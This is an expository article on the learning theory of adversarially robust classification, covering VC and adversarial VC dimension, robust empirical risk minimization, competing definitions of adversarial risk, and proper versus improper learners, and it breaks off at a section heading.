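# PAC learnability and complexity measures for adversarially robust classification

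## What does it mean to learn a classifier that resists adversarial examples?

Adversarially robust classification is the problem of learning, from labelled examples, a classifier that still gives the right label after an adversary has altered its input within stated limits. The problem belongs to machine learning theory, but it arose in practice because classifiers that do very well on ordinary test data can mislabel inputs that differ very slightly from that data.

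An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The attacker might add noise to a photograph, too faint for a person to notice, that changes an image classifier's answer, or put a few small stickers on a real traffic sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023), a doctoral thesis that sets out much of the theory, describes both cases in its opening pages.

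Researchers have proposed many defences, but the record is poor. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, recount how stronger or better-adapted attacks later broke many of the heuristic ones. Defences that come with proofs have been hard to scale to large networks and datasets. More testing cannot guarantee that a heuristic defence is robust, because each test covers only known attacks, while a photograph has an astronomical number of slight variants and the attacker needs only one that works. A guarantee has to cover all of them. Learning theory aims to prove, before any data arrive, that a given learning procedure with enough examples will probably produce a classifier that is right on every allowed variant of most inputs. Such a proof does not certify any one photograph.

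### Learning without an adversary

The framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives m independent examples from an unknown distribution D and outputs a classifier. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input and y is a positive or negative label. The classifier's risk is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from D.

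No learner can succeed on every distribution without some assumption, so the theory compares the learner with the best classifier in a hypothesis class H, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a given architecture. A learner PAC-learns H if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a number of examples that, whatever the distribution, brings its risk within ε of the best risk in H with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample complexity of H is the smallest number of examples with which some learner can achieve this. The realizable setting assumes that some classifier in H has zero risk. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, so even the best risk in H may be above zero.

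*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) illustrates this with the concept of a man of "medium build", whose height and weight each lie in some range. On a plot of height against weight, the concept is a rectangle, which the learner must find from a sample of labeled men. A simple learner outputs the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so the learner errs only in the margin between the two. If we draw a strip of probability ε/4 along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, and the sample has a point in every strip, then the margin has probability at most ε. The chance that m examples all miss a given strip is at most (1 − ε/4)^m, so the chance that they miss at least one of the four is at most 4e^(−εm/4), which falls to δ once m reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ). With ε and δ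 both at 0.05, a sample of 351 men is enough to keep the error to at most 5% with probability at least 95%, whatever the distribution of heights and weights.

That argument depends on the geometry of rectangles, which the general theory replaces with a single number. H shatters a set of points if, for every labelling of those points, some member of H produces that labelling. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of H, written d, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. Thresholds on the line, where the classifier with threshold t labels x positive when x ≥ t, have d = 1, because a single point can receive either label, but no threshold labels the left of two points positive and the right one negative. Intervals, which label points inside them positive and points outside negative, have d = 2, because two points can receive all four labellings, but no interval contains the outer two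 of three points and leaves out the middle one. The rectangles above have d = 4.

The classical theorem is that H is PAC learnable if and only if d is finite. Blumer and colleagues, who built on earlier work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, also proved that in the realizable setting the learner need not be clever. Any rule that outputs a member of H consistent with the sample will do, given

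m = max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples. For rectangles at the same ε and δ this comes to about 5,100, against 351 from the tailor-made argument, which gives an idea of what generality costs. In the agnostic setting the corresponding rule is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the member of H with the fewest errors on the training sample. It succeeds with a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

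### Why the classical theorem holds

Two facts carry the proof. Sauer's lemma is a fact about counting: a class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

different labellings of any m points, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For m up to d this allows all 2^m labellings. Beyond d the count grows only like m^d. Intervals meet the bound exactly. On 20 points they produce 211 labellings out of a conceivable 1,048,576.

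The other fact is uniform convergence, the property that training error is close to true error for every classifier in H at once. For one classifier fixed in advance, this follows from the law of large numbers, and the probability of a gap larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²m). But the learner chooses its classifier after seeing the data, and in an infinite class some bad classifier might have low training error by luck. To bound the probability of this, the proof compares the training sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Only the labellings of those 2m points matter, and by Sauer's lemma there are at most about m^d of them. Each has an exponentially small probability of failure, so the sum of these probabilities still vanishes as m grows. The learner can then safely pick the classifier with the smallest training error.

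ERM is a proper learner, which means it always outputs a member of H. An improper learner may output any function, such as a majority vote of members of H. For example, the majority vote of the intervals [0, 3], [0, 1] and [2, 3] is positive on [0, 1] and [2, 3] but negative in the gap between them, which no single interval can match. In ordinary PAC learning, allowing improper learners reduces the number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor and does not change which classes can be learned.

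Analyzing votes among classifiers requires one more quantity, the dual VC dimension d*, which comes from swapping the roles of points and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers in H such that, for every way of assigning labels to the classifiers, some point receives exactly those labels from them. A learner may want to replace a vote among a vast number of classifiers with a vote among a small random sample of them. The sample must reflect the full vote at every point at once, which is again uniform convergence, with the classifiers as the data. The sample size needed depends on d*.

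The dual dimension is at most 2^(d+1) − 1. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, notes that some classes attain this bound, but that for many natural ones, including linear classifiers, d* equals d or is polynomial in d. To see how d* can exceed d, let the inputs be all seven-bit strings, and let H consist of seven classifiers, the i-th of which outputs the i-th bit. Every pattern of seven outputs occurs on some input, so d* = 7. But seven classifiers cannot produce all eight labellings of three points, so d is only 2.

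### Adding the adversary

The robust version adds a perturbation map U, which assigns to each input x the set U(x) of inputs that an adversary may substitute for x at test time. For images, a common choice of U lets every pixel value change by at most some small amount ρ. The general theory assumes almost nothing about U. The sets need not be balls, be small, or even contain x.

The robust risk of a classifier h is then

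R_U(h) = Pr over (x, y) from D [ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ].

An example counts as an error if the classifier predicts a label other than y for even one z in U(x). This formula keeps y fixed across U(x), but other definitions of adversarial risk do not. If U(x) contains only x, the robust risk equals the ordinary risk.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, defined robust PAC learning by replacing the ordinary risk with the robust risk R_U. For every distribution, the learner must output a predictor whose robust risk is within ε of the smallest in H, with probability at least 1 − δ. The realizable setting requires some member of H to have zero robust risk, which is a stronger condition than zero ordinary risk. The training examples are clean and the adversary acts only at test time, so this problem differs from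 learning on poisoned data.

The obvious learner is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM). Given examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m), it outputs a member h of H that minimizes

(1/m) Σᵢ max over z in U(xᵢ) of 1[h(z) ≠ yᵢ],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words, it makes the fewest robust errors on the training sample.

Adversarial training, which Hanneke and Shaeiri regard as arguably the most successful defence in practice, is a rough version of RERM. For each training example, it searches U(x) for a perturbation that raises the network's loss, usually by following the gradient, and then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss at that perturbation. The loss is a smooth substitute for the number of errors, which has no useful gradient. The search may miss the worst perturbation, in which case the network looks more robust on its training data than it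 is. The final parameters also may not be the best that the architecture allows. A theorem about RERM therefore describes adversarial training without these imperfections. Negative results about RERM are more informative for practice than positive ones, because better optimization cannot fix a problem that defeats exact RERM.

### Thresholds on a line

In the threshold example, suppose the training sample has negatives at 1 and 2 and positives at 5 and 6. Ordinary ERM may return any threshold t above 2 and up to 5, since all of these fit the sample perfectly.

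Now suppose the adversary can move each point by at most 1. It can move the negative at 2 up to 3, so t must be above 3. It can move the positive at 5 down to 4, so t can be at most 4. Any t above 3 and up to 4 is robustly correct on all four points, and RERM returns one of these. Ordinary ERM might well have chosen a threshold of 2.5, which misclassifies the negative at 2 if the adversary moves it to 2.9.

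At radius 2 the picture changes.

| Threshold | Points with a robust error |
|---|---|
| t ≤ 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 < t ≤ 4 | 2 and 5 |
| t > 4 | 5 and 6 |

Every threshold makes robust errors on two of the four points, so the best robust training error is one half. A richer class would not help, because the adversary can move both the negative at 1 and the positive at 5 to the point 3, where any label is wrong for one of them. It can also move the points at 2 and 6 to 4, so every classifier makes at least two robust errors. The data and the class are the same as before, and some threshold still classifies the unperturbed points perfectly, but the larger radius has turned a realizable problem into an agnostic one.

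Thresholds are also easy because the worst perturbation of each example is the same for every threshold. For radius r, a threshold is robustly correct on a negative at x exactly when it is correct on a negative at x + r, and robustly correct on a positive at x exactly when it is correct on a positive at x − r. One can therefore shift the negatives right by r and the positives left by r, then apply the classical theory unchanged. Montasser and colleagues point out that robust learning does not in general reduce to ordinary learning with a modified class or a modified loss. For an arbitrary H and U, there may be no single worst perturbation to shift an example to, because the perturbation that causes an error depends on which classifier the learner is considering.

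That dependence puts the classical argument in doubt. In ordinary learning, finite VC dimension, uniform convergence and the success of ERM are equivalent. This equivalence fails for robust risk, since there are classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. Finite VC dimension is still enough for an improper learner, however. In 2026, Montasser (for the realizable setting) and Hanneke and Shaeiri (for both settings) proved that, in the worst case over distributions and perturbation maps, such a learner needs no more examples than ordinary learning does, up to constant factors.

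## Does the choice of definition change what can be learned?

The robust risk R_U keeps the label of x fixed across U(x). This makes sense for a photograph of a cat with faint noise added, which still shows a cat, but less sense for an input near the border between two classes, where a small change can alter the true label. Other definitions of adversarial error treat such inputs differently, and some very simple classes are learnable under some definitions but not others.

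Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by the label that each compares with the classifier's prediction at the perturbed point. Write c for the true classifier, h for the learned one, x for the original input and z for a perturbed one. The adversary succeeds at x if some allowed z has

- h(z) ≠ c(x), under corrupted-instance risk, which is R_U;
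- h(z) ≠ c(z), under error-region risk;
- h(z) ≠ h(x), under prediction-change risk.

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball" and error-region risk "exact in the ball", where the ball is the set of inputs the adversary can reach.

Suppose the true classifier labels a number positive when it is at least 3.5, and the adversary can move the input 3 by at most 1, to any number from 2 to 4. Three threshold classifiers perform as follows on this input.

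| Threshold of h | Constant in the ball | Exact in the ball | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (the truth) | error | no error | error |
| 4.5 | no error | error | no error |
| 1 | error | error | no error |

The true classifier correctly labels 3 negative and 4 positive, but the constant-in-the-ball definition counts the label of 4 as an error because it differs from the label of 3. A threshold of 4.5 labels the whole interval negative, so it has no error under that definition, although it mislabels everything from 3.5 to 4. A threshold of 1 labels the whole interval positive, which is wrong for 3 itself.

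Even the true classifier can have a high constant-in-the-ball risk. Much of the work on these definitions takes inputs to be strings of n bits and lets the adversary flip up to ρ of them. A parity function reports whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd, so flipping any one of those bits changes the answer. A parity function therefore has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 even when it is the true classifier. For this reason, Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact definition, under which the true classifier always has zero risk. However, a learner using the exact definition cannot compute its own loss on a training example without knowing the true labels of points it has never seen. With the constant-in-the-ball definition, the learner needs only the example's label, and the definition still makes sense when labels are noisy and no true classifier exists.

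The prediction-change definition can also overstate how robust a classifier is. Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on monotone conjunctions, which label a string positive when certain bits are all 1. On uniformly random strings, an adversary needs on average about half as many flips as the learned conjunction h has bits to change its prediction. To reach a string that h mislabels, the adversary needs on average at most one more flip than the number of bits in the shorter of h and the true conjunction c. If h has 100 bits and c has 10, these averages are 50 and at most 11, so prediction change overstates the robustness of h more than fourfold. A standard learner for this class starts with all n bits and deletes some, which often leaves h with more bits than c.

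### When the definitions agree

If the true label never changes within the adversary's reach, then c(z) = c(x), and the constant and exact definitions give the same errors. Prediction change also gives the same errors if h classifies the original input correctly. Diochnos and colleagues give the example of images whose perturbed versions look the same to people. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) recommends the constant definition where a wide margin separates the classes, and the exact one where much of the probability mass lies near the boundary.

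This agreement always holds in the realizable setting of robust learning, because the member of H with zero robust risk assigns the label of almost every example x to all of U(x). If we take that member as the truth, the two risks are equal for every classifier. The theorem that finite VC dimension is enough therefore also applies to the exact definition, as long as the distribution separates the classes in this way.

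### Why random examples are not enough

Without that separation, exact-in-the-ball learning can be impossible. The simplest case in Gourdeau and colleagues uses dictators, classifiers that output a single bit of the input. Suppose the true classifier outputs either the first bit or the second, and these bits are equal in every string the distribution produces. The two candidates then give identical labels on any sample, however large, and an ordinary learner can pick either and have zero risk. But an adversary who flips the first bit creates a string on which the candidates disagree, and any classifier must be wrong there under one of them. The classifier's exact risks against the two candidates therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of these risks is 1/2 or more.

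Gourdeau and colleagues extended this to every nontrivial class. A class is trivial if it has at most two members and they disagree on every input. For every other class, there is a distribution on which no learner succeeds with a polynomial number of examples, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. They prove this by choosing two members that agree on one input but disagree on another input one bit flip away, and concentrating the distribution around the first input.

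This does not contradict the theorem that finite VC dimension suffices for robust learning, because that theorem uses R_U and compares the learner with the best member of H. Under R_U every dictator has risk 1, since the adversary can always flip the bit that determines the dictator's output. Any hypothesis the learner outputs therefore does at least as well as the best dictator. Every learner thus succeeds on this class under the constant definition, although none can under the exact definition.

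### Conjunctions and the logarithmic budget

The distribution in the dictator example is unnatural because it gives no probability to strings whose first two bits differ. We can rule this out by assuming that the distribution is log-Lipschitz, which means that for some constant α, the probabilities of any two strings that differ in one bit are within a factor α of each other. The uniform distribution satisfies this with α = 1. Under this assumption, exact-in-the-ball learning becomes possible for some classes, but only up to a certain adversary budget.

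Two monotone conjunctions that share no bits, each of length 2ρ, show where the limit comes from. A uniformly random string satisfies a given one with probability 2^(−2ρ), so a modest sample will probably contain only negatives, and a learner cannot tell from it which of the two is the target. But about half the bits of each conjunction are already 1 in a typical string, so ρ flips are often enough to satisfy one conjunction and not the other. With ρ = 10, a sample of 363,000 strings has about an even chance of containing no positive example of either, yet the adversary can make the two disagree on at least about half of all strings.

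*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for any κ below 2 and large enough n, robust learning of monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution takes at least 2^(κρ) examples, while ordinary learning takes a number proportional to n. This lower bound is polynomial in n if ρ grows like log n, but exceeds every polynomial if ρ grows faster.

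The 2019 paper had already proved that learning is feasible up to that limit with the standard learner, which starts with the conjunction of all n bits and deletes every bit that is 0 in some positive example. If the true conjunction is short, positive examples are common enough for a polynomial sample to leave exactly the true bits. If it is long, the learner may never see a positive example, but it is robust even without identifying the true conjunction. Its own conjunction always includes all the true bits, so it can be wrong only on strings that satisfy the true conjunction, and an adversary flipping log n bits can almost never reach one.

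The logarithmic limit concerns only what a learner can find out from data, but a cruder limit applies to any classifier with a little ordinary error, however the classifier was produced. Diochnos and colleagues proved that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of uniform n-bit strings, an adversary can raise its exact-in-the-ball risk to one half by flipping about 1.17√n bits, which is 117 bits for n = 10,000.

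In the decision-list paper, Gourdeau and colleagues extended the positive result to k-decision lists, which are sequences of if-then rules whose conditions each test at most k bits. The sample size is polynomial in 1/ε for fixed k and α, but the bound on its degree is of order 8^k(1+α)^(2k²). For k = 2 and the uniform distribution, that expression is 16,384, so the theorem shows that learning is feasible in principle but gives no usable sample size. They left open whether every sample-efficient PAC learner also withstands log n flips under the uniform distribution, though the results for all the classes studied by then suggested that the answer was yes.

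### What queries restore

A learner that can make membership queries, which ask for the label of any string it chooses, can learn monotone conjunctions whatever the adversary's budget. The string of all ones is always positive, and setting one bit to 0 makes it negative exactly when that bit belongs to the conjunction, so n queries, one per bit, identify the conjunction. However, someone has to answer the queries, and Gourdeau and colleagues recount that when Baum and Lang studied such a learner on handwritten characters in 1992, its queries often looked meaningless to the people labelling them.

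With local membership queries, the learner avoids this by asking only about points near the training examples. These queries do not raise the logarithmic limit for general conjunctions, which may require some bits to be 0 and others to be 1. For any set of 2ρ bits, 2^(2ρ) different conjunctions use all of them, and a negative answer eliminates at most one. After 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries, the learner may still have seen only negative labels. This argument does not cover monotone conjunctions, because only one uses all the bits in a given set. Gourdeau and colleagues left that case open.

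A local equivalence query is more powerful. The learner submits a classifier and a training point, and the oracle either confirms that the classifier agrees with the target function everywhere within radius λ of that point or returns a counterexample. Robust learning can still fail if λ is smaller than the adversary's radius ρ. Suppose that every example is the all-zeros string, and that the target function requires either the first ρ bits or the first ρ + 1 bits to be 1. The nearest string on which these two possible targets disagree is ρ flips away, so the adversary can reach it but the oracle can't return it as a counterexample.

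At λ = ρ the obstacle disappears, and conjunctions become learnable under every distribution with a number of examples and queries of order (n + log(1/δ))/ε, because each counterexample lets the learner delete at least one of its 2n initial conditions. Thresholds on the real line pose a different problem, because the oracle can keep returning counterexamples ever closer to the true threshold. Gourdeau and colleagues solved this by limiting the adversary's precision, so that a counterexample must lie at least τ inside a region where the classifier disagrees with the true threshold. On the interval from 0 to 1 with τ = 1/1024, a learner can then limit its mistakes to nine.

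This oracle is a strong assumption because it requires the true label of every point within the adversary's reach. Gourdeau and colleagues liken its use to adversarial training. But ordinary adversarial training gives every perturbed point the original example's label, so it may train the network on wrong labels near a class boundary.

### One radius for every input

The constant definition still has that problem when the radius is chosen in advance. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, give an example with two equally likely points less than r apart, one always labeled 0 and the other always labeled 1. The classifier that labels both correctly has a robust risk of 1. A classifier that gives the same label everywhere has a robust risk of 1/2, the lowest possible, although it is wrong half the time even with no adversary. A learner that approaches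 the lowest robust risk therefore moves away from the correct classifier.

The harm done by a fixed radius depends on how much data lies near the boundary. Chowdhury and Urner proved that if at most a fraction ε of the probability lies within r of the boundary of the best ordinary classifier, then that classifier's robust risk is within ε of the lowest possible, and the most robust classifier's ordinary risk is within ε of the best. With a slightly larger r, the two classifiers can disagree on half of the data. Such extreme cases may be unusual. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) contains several one-dimensional examples in which the boundary with the lowest robust risk lies near the ordinary one. It also shows that classifiers with equally low robust risk can differ in ordinary accuracy, so choosing carefully among them can reduce the conflict between robustness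 and accuracy.

Chowdhury and Urner's remedy is to give each training point a ball whose radius is at most half the distance to the nearest training point with the opposite label, so balls with different labels never overlap. In the earlier sample, with negatives at 1 and 2 and positives at 5 and 6, every threshold made robust errors on two points when the radius was uniformly 2. The adaptive radii are 2 for the outer points and 1.5 for the inner ones, and a threshold of 3.5 classifies all four balls correctly. Chowdhury and Urner also proved that if labels are deterministic, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest point still approaches perfect ordinary accuracy when it trains on points drawn from these balls. The theorem does not bound the classifier's robust error, and the sample size it requires grows faster than exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

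Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, define an ideal classifier for learners to approach. It agrees with the most accurate classifier possible where data occur, and it gives every other point the label of the nearest place where data occur. It is robust around each x on the region V_x, which contains every point closer to x than to any data that should have the other label. This robustness does not reduce its accuracy, and no equally accurate classifier can be robust on a strictly larger region around every input.

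A vote among the k nearest training points approaches this ideal if k grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size m and k/m shrinks to zero. For ordinary accuracy, k only needs to grow without limit, however slowly. Robustness requires faster growth because the classifier must be right across almost all of V_x at once, and Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give a distribution on which logarithmic growth is not enough. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so unlike a PAC bound it doesn't give a number of examples that suffices for every distribution. The general theory allows a perturbation map with U(x) = V_x, but a learner must know U to carry out RERM, and V_x depends on the unknown distribution.

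## When does robustness on the training data carry over to new data?

RERM minimizes robust error on the training sample, but the aim is low robust risk on new data. A classifier's robust generalization gap is the difference between these two quantities. If this gap is at most ε/2 for every classifier in H at once, the classifier that RERM returns has robust risk within ε of the best in H.

A stronger adversary can only raise the best achievable robust risk, but it can either widen or narrow the gap between robust risk on the training data and on new data. *PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) shows that the adversarial VC dimension controls this gap in place of the standard VC dimension.

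### Corrupted classifiers

Their idea is to move the adversary out of the data and into the classifier. They replace each h in H with a corrupted classifier h̃, which has three possible outputs:

- h̃(x) = +1 if h labels every point of U(x) positive;
- h̃(x) = −1 if h labels every point of U(x) negative;
- h̃(x) = ⊥ if U(x) contains points of both labels.

The symbol ⊥ means "always wrong" and counts as an error whatever the true label is, because the adversary can choose a point that the classifier labels incorrectly. For example, if a threshold classifier labels x positive when x ≥ 3.5 and the adversary can move x by at most 1, the classifier's corrupted version is negative below 2.5, positive from 4.5 upwards, and ⊥ in between.

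An example (x, y) is a robust error for h exactly when h̃(x) differs from y, so the robust risk of h equals the ordinary risk of h̃. This is not quite a reduction to ordinary learning, because no example can have the label ⊥. Under the classical theorem, finite VC dimension is both sufficient and necessary for learning, but only the sufficiency carries over.

The VC dimension applies to functions with two outputs, and h̃ has three, so Cullina and colleagues consider only whether h̃ is right or wrong. The robust loss of h equals 1 on labelled examples where h makes a robust error and 0 on the others. The robust loss class contains this function for every h in H, and its VC dimension is called the adversarial VC dimension of H, written v here. It is the largest number of labelled examples on which members of H can make robust errors in every possible pattern. Without an adversary, v equals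 d, because for fixed labels each pattern of errors corresponds to exactly one pattern of predictions.

From here the classical proof goes through. Sauer's lemma limits the number of error patterns on a sample, and uniform convergence follows. Cullina and colleagues conclude that, for some universal constant C, RERM succeeds in the agnostic setting with at most

m = C · (v log(v/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

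examples. They note that a finer counting technique called chaining improves this, and Montasser's thesis gives the bound without the extra logarithm, as a number of order (v + log(1/δ))/ε². In both versions v does the work that d does in the classical bound, so the question is how large v is.

### Linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, also called halfspaces, the adversary makes no difference to the dimension. A halfspace in p dimensions labels x positive when w·x > b, and the class has VC dimension p + 1. Suppose the adversary can add to x any vector from a set B that is closed, convex and symmetric about the origin. Cullina and colleagues proved that

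v = p + 1 − dim(V),

where V is the largest linear subspace inside B. A bounded norm ball contains no line, so dim(V) = 0 and v = p + 1. This answered a question that other researchers had raised at about the same time, whether learning halfspaces takes more data when there is an adversary. The theorem concerns the worst case over distributions, so there may still be particular distributions on which the adversary makes learning much more expensive.

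When B is bounded, v cannot exceed p + 1, as the following argument shows. Each labelled example (xᵢ, yᵢ) has a score sᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b), which is positive when the halfspace labels xᵢ correctly. The adversary can lower any score by at most M, the largest value of w·u over vectors u in B, so the halfspace is robustly correct on xᵢ exactly when sᵢ > M. M depends on w but is the same for every example.

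For any p + 2 examples, the scores are linear in only p + 1 parameters (w and b), so there are fixed coefficients λᵢ, not all zero, such that Σ λᵢsᵢ = 0 for every halfspace. Flipping all their signs if necessary, we can assume that Σ λᵢ ≥ 0, so at least one λᵢ is positive. Suppose some halfspace were robustly correct on exactly the examples with positive λᵢ. Their scores would all exceed M and the others would be at most M, so Σ λᵢsᵢ would be greater than M Σ λᵢ ≥ 0, which is a contradiction. No halfspace produces this error pattern, so halfspaces cannot shatter p + 2 examples. Setting M = 0 gives a proof for the case with no adversary.

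In the other direction, ordinary halfspaces shatter some set of p + 1 points. If we spread these points far enough apart, the perturbation sets become small compared with the distances between them, and the same halfspaces produce every pattern of robust errors.

The subspace V matters when the adversary can change some feature without limit. Any halfspace that gives this feature a nonzero weight is then ⊥ everywhere, so the useful halfspaces ignore the feature and have one fewer parameter. If the adversary completely controls two of ten features, v is 9 instead of 11.

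*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives a more general condition, which also covers linear classifiers with norm balls. A proper learner can learn H robustly if H and its margin class both have finite VC dimension. The margin class contains one set for each h in H, made up of the inputs x for which h gives both labels to points in U(x). If x belongs to U(x), h makes a robust error at x exactly when it mislabels x or x is in this set, and the set does not depend on y.

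### When the dimension grows or shrinks

Cullina and colleagues also showed that v can be arbitrarily larger or arbitrarily smaller than d.

The following example shows that v can be larger than d. Let the inputs be lists of p integers, and let each classifier label a single list c positive and all others negative. This class has d = 1, because no classifier labels two inputs positive. Suppose the adversary can change each coordinate by at most 1. Take p negative examples e₁, …, e_p, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The classifier with positive point c makes a robust error on eᵢ exactly when the adversary can change eᵢ into c. To produce any given pattern of errors, set the i-th coordinate of c to 0 if the classifier should be wrong on eᵢ, and to −1 if it should be right. The adversary cannot change the 1 in eᵢ to −1, because they differ by 2, but all the other differences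 are at most 1. The class therefore produces all 2^p patterns, so v is at least p.

As a result, RERM can generalize very poorly. Let p = 1,000, and let the distribution be uniform over these 1,000 negative examples. The classifier with c = (−1, …, −1) has zero robust risk. But after 500 training examples, RERM may return the classifier whose c is −1 at the positions of the examples it has seen and 0 elsewhere. This classifier makes no robust errors on the training data and has a robust risk of at least 50%.

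A more powerful adversary can make v smaller. If U(x) is the whole input space, every classifier that uses both labels is ⊥ everywhere. This leaves at most three robust loss functions: those of the two constant classifiers and the one that is always 1. Shattering two examples requires four patterns, so v is at most 1, even if H contains every possible function and d is infinite. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) point out in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* that any class is trivially learnable against this adversary, since only constant predictions can be robust. The VC dimension is therefore not a lower bound on the data that robust learning needs for a given U.

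A similar result holds under the exact-in-the-ball definition, which counts an error when the learned and true classifiers disagree somewhere within the adversary's reach. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers strings of n bits and an adversary who can flip up to n − 1 bits, and so can reach every string except the opposite of the original. The robust loss then has VC dimension at most 2 for every class of classifiers. If three strings were shattered, some pair of classifiers would disagree within reach of the first string but not of the other two. Any disagreement would have to be at the opposites of both the second and third strings, which is impossible because those opposites are different strings.

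### Neural networks

Much less is known about neural networks. Qi and Wilder (2019), in *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, studied networks in which every neuron is a halfspace, meaning that it outputs one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. By multiplying the Sauer bounds for the neurons, they found that a network with E connections produces at most (em)^E labellings of m points, where e is the base of natural logarithms, and so has VC dimension of order E log E. The adversary corrupts only the inputs to the first layer, and by the halfspace theorem this does not change the dimension of those neurons. They therefore concluded that the network's adversarial VC dimension is also of order E log E.

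The last step seems to have a gap, because a single perturbation changes the input to all the first-layer neurons at once. Suppose the input is one number, the adversary can move it by up to 2, and a network answers positive only when its two neurons are both on. In the first network, one neuron is on above 1 and the other below −1, so an adversary who starts from 0 can switch on either neuron but never both. In the second, one is on above −1 and the other below 1, so both are on at 0, though the adversary can switch off either one. The corrupted neurons output ⊥ at 0 in both networks, but only the second network can answer positive. Counting the outputs of corrupted neurons therefore does not count the network's robust errors. This argument does not prove the bound, though the bound may still be true.

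Qi and Wilder left open the case of activation functions that practical networks use, such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. These neurons output real numbers, so the count of labellings per neuron no longer applies. Qi and Wilder suggest that real networks may be vulnerable because they are trained on far fewer examples than the theory requires. For a network with a million connections, their upper bound on the dimension is about 44 million. A better bound still wouldn't show that any network is robust, because it would limit only the gap between performance on training data and on new data, and a network can do equally badly on both.

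### Finitely many perturbations

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, showed that if d is finite and no U(x) has more than k members, the dimension v is at most of order d log k, and therefore finite. An earlier version of their work gave a sample complexity bound roughly proportional to k.

The proof starts by listing every perturbation of every training example, which turns m examples into at most mk points. The labels h gives these points determine which examples it gets robustly wrong. H therefore cannot produce more patterns of robust errors on the sample than labellings of the list, and by Sauer's lemma there are at most (emk/d)^d labellings. Shattering m examples takes 2^m patterns, which soon exceeds this number as m grows. For d = 10, this limits v to 153 when k is a thousand and to 260 when k is a million.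 *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) states the slightly weaker bound d log(dk). The form of Sauer's lemma used here removes the extra d inside the logarithm.

Even the logarithm of k can be large. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If the adversary can raise or lower each by up to 8 brightness levels, k can be as large as 17^3072, which makes the bound on v about 12,600 times d.

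In the realizable setting, the d log k bound implies that RERM can learn from on the order of d log(k)/ε examples, up to smaller logarithmic factors. Montasser (2026) removes the log k factor by bagging, which takes a majority vote among classifiers that RERM returns on random resamples of the data. This method needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, regardless of the number of perturbations. However, the majority-vote classifier may not belong to H, and the learner must run RERM on the order of d* times instead of once.

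A better analysis of a single run of robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) cannot remove the log k factor in general, where k is the size of each perturbation set. One counterexample is the class of classifiers that label a single point positive, with perturbation sets of size k = 3^p. The VC dimension d of this class is only 1, but RERM can still have a robust risk of 50% after p/2 examples, and p is proportional to log k.

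### What a large dimension leaves open

The counting argument gives no bound if the perturbation sets are infinite, as with balls of real-valued inputs. Montasser independently constructed classes with d = 1 and arbitrarily large v. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) finds equally large gaps for some natural relaxations of the robust loss.

An infinite v makes this proof fail, but it doesn't rule out learning as an infinite VC dimension does in ordinary learning, because a learner can do well without uniform convergence over H. For example, suppose each classifier in H labels exactly one point positive. Then v is at least p, and every member of H makes a robust error on every positive example, because the adversary can always move the input off that point. A learner that always answers negative is also wrong on every positive example, but it is right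 on every negative one. It therefore does at least as well as the best member of H on every distribution, without using any training examples.

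## Why can a learner fail if it must choose from its own class?

When RERM fails on a class, another proper learner may still succeed. RERM can generalize very poorly on the earlier class of classifiers that each label a single list of integers positive, but a proper learner that ignores the data does well on it. This learner fixes N lists so far apart that no input can be perturbed into two of them, and picks one at random as its positive list. Each negative example is then a robust error for at most one of the N candidates. All classifiers in the class do equally badly on positive examples, so the learner's average excess risk is at most 1/N.

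In 2019, Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 and a perturbation map for which every proper learner fails, however many examples it receives, even in the realizable setting.

### Two inputs and four classifiers

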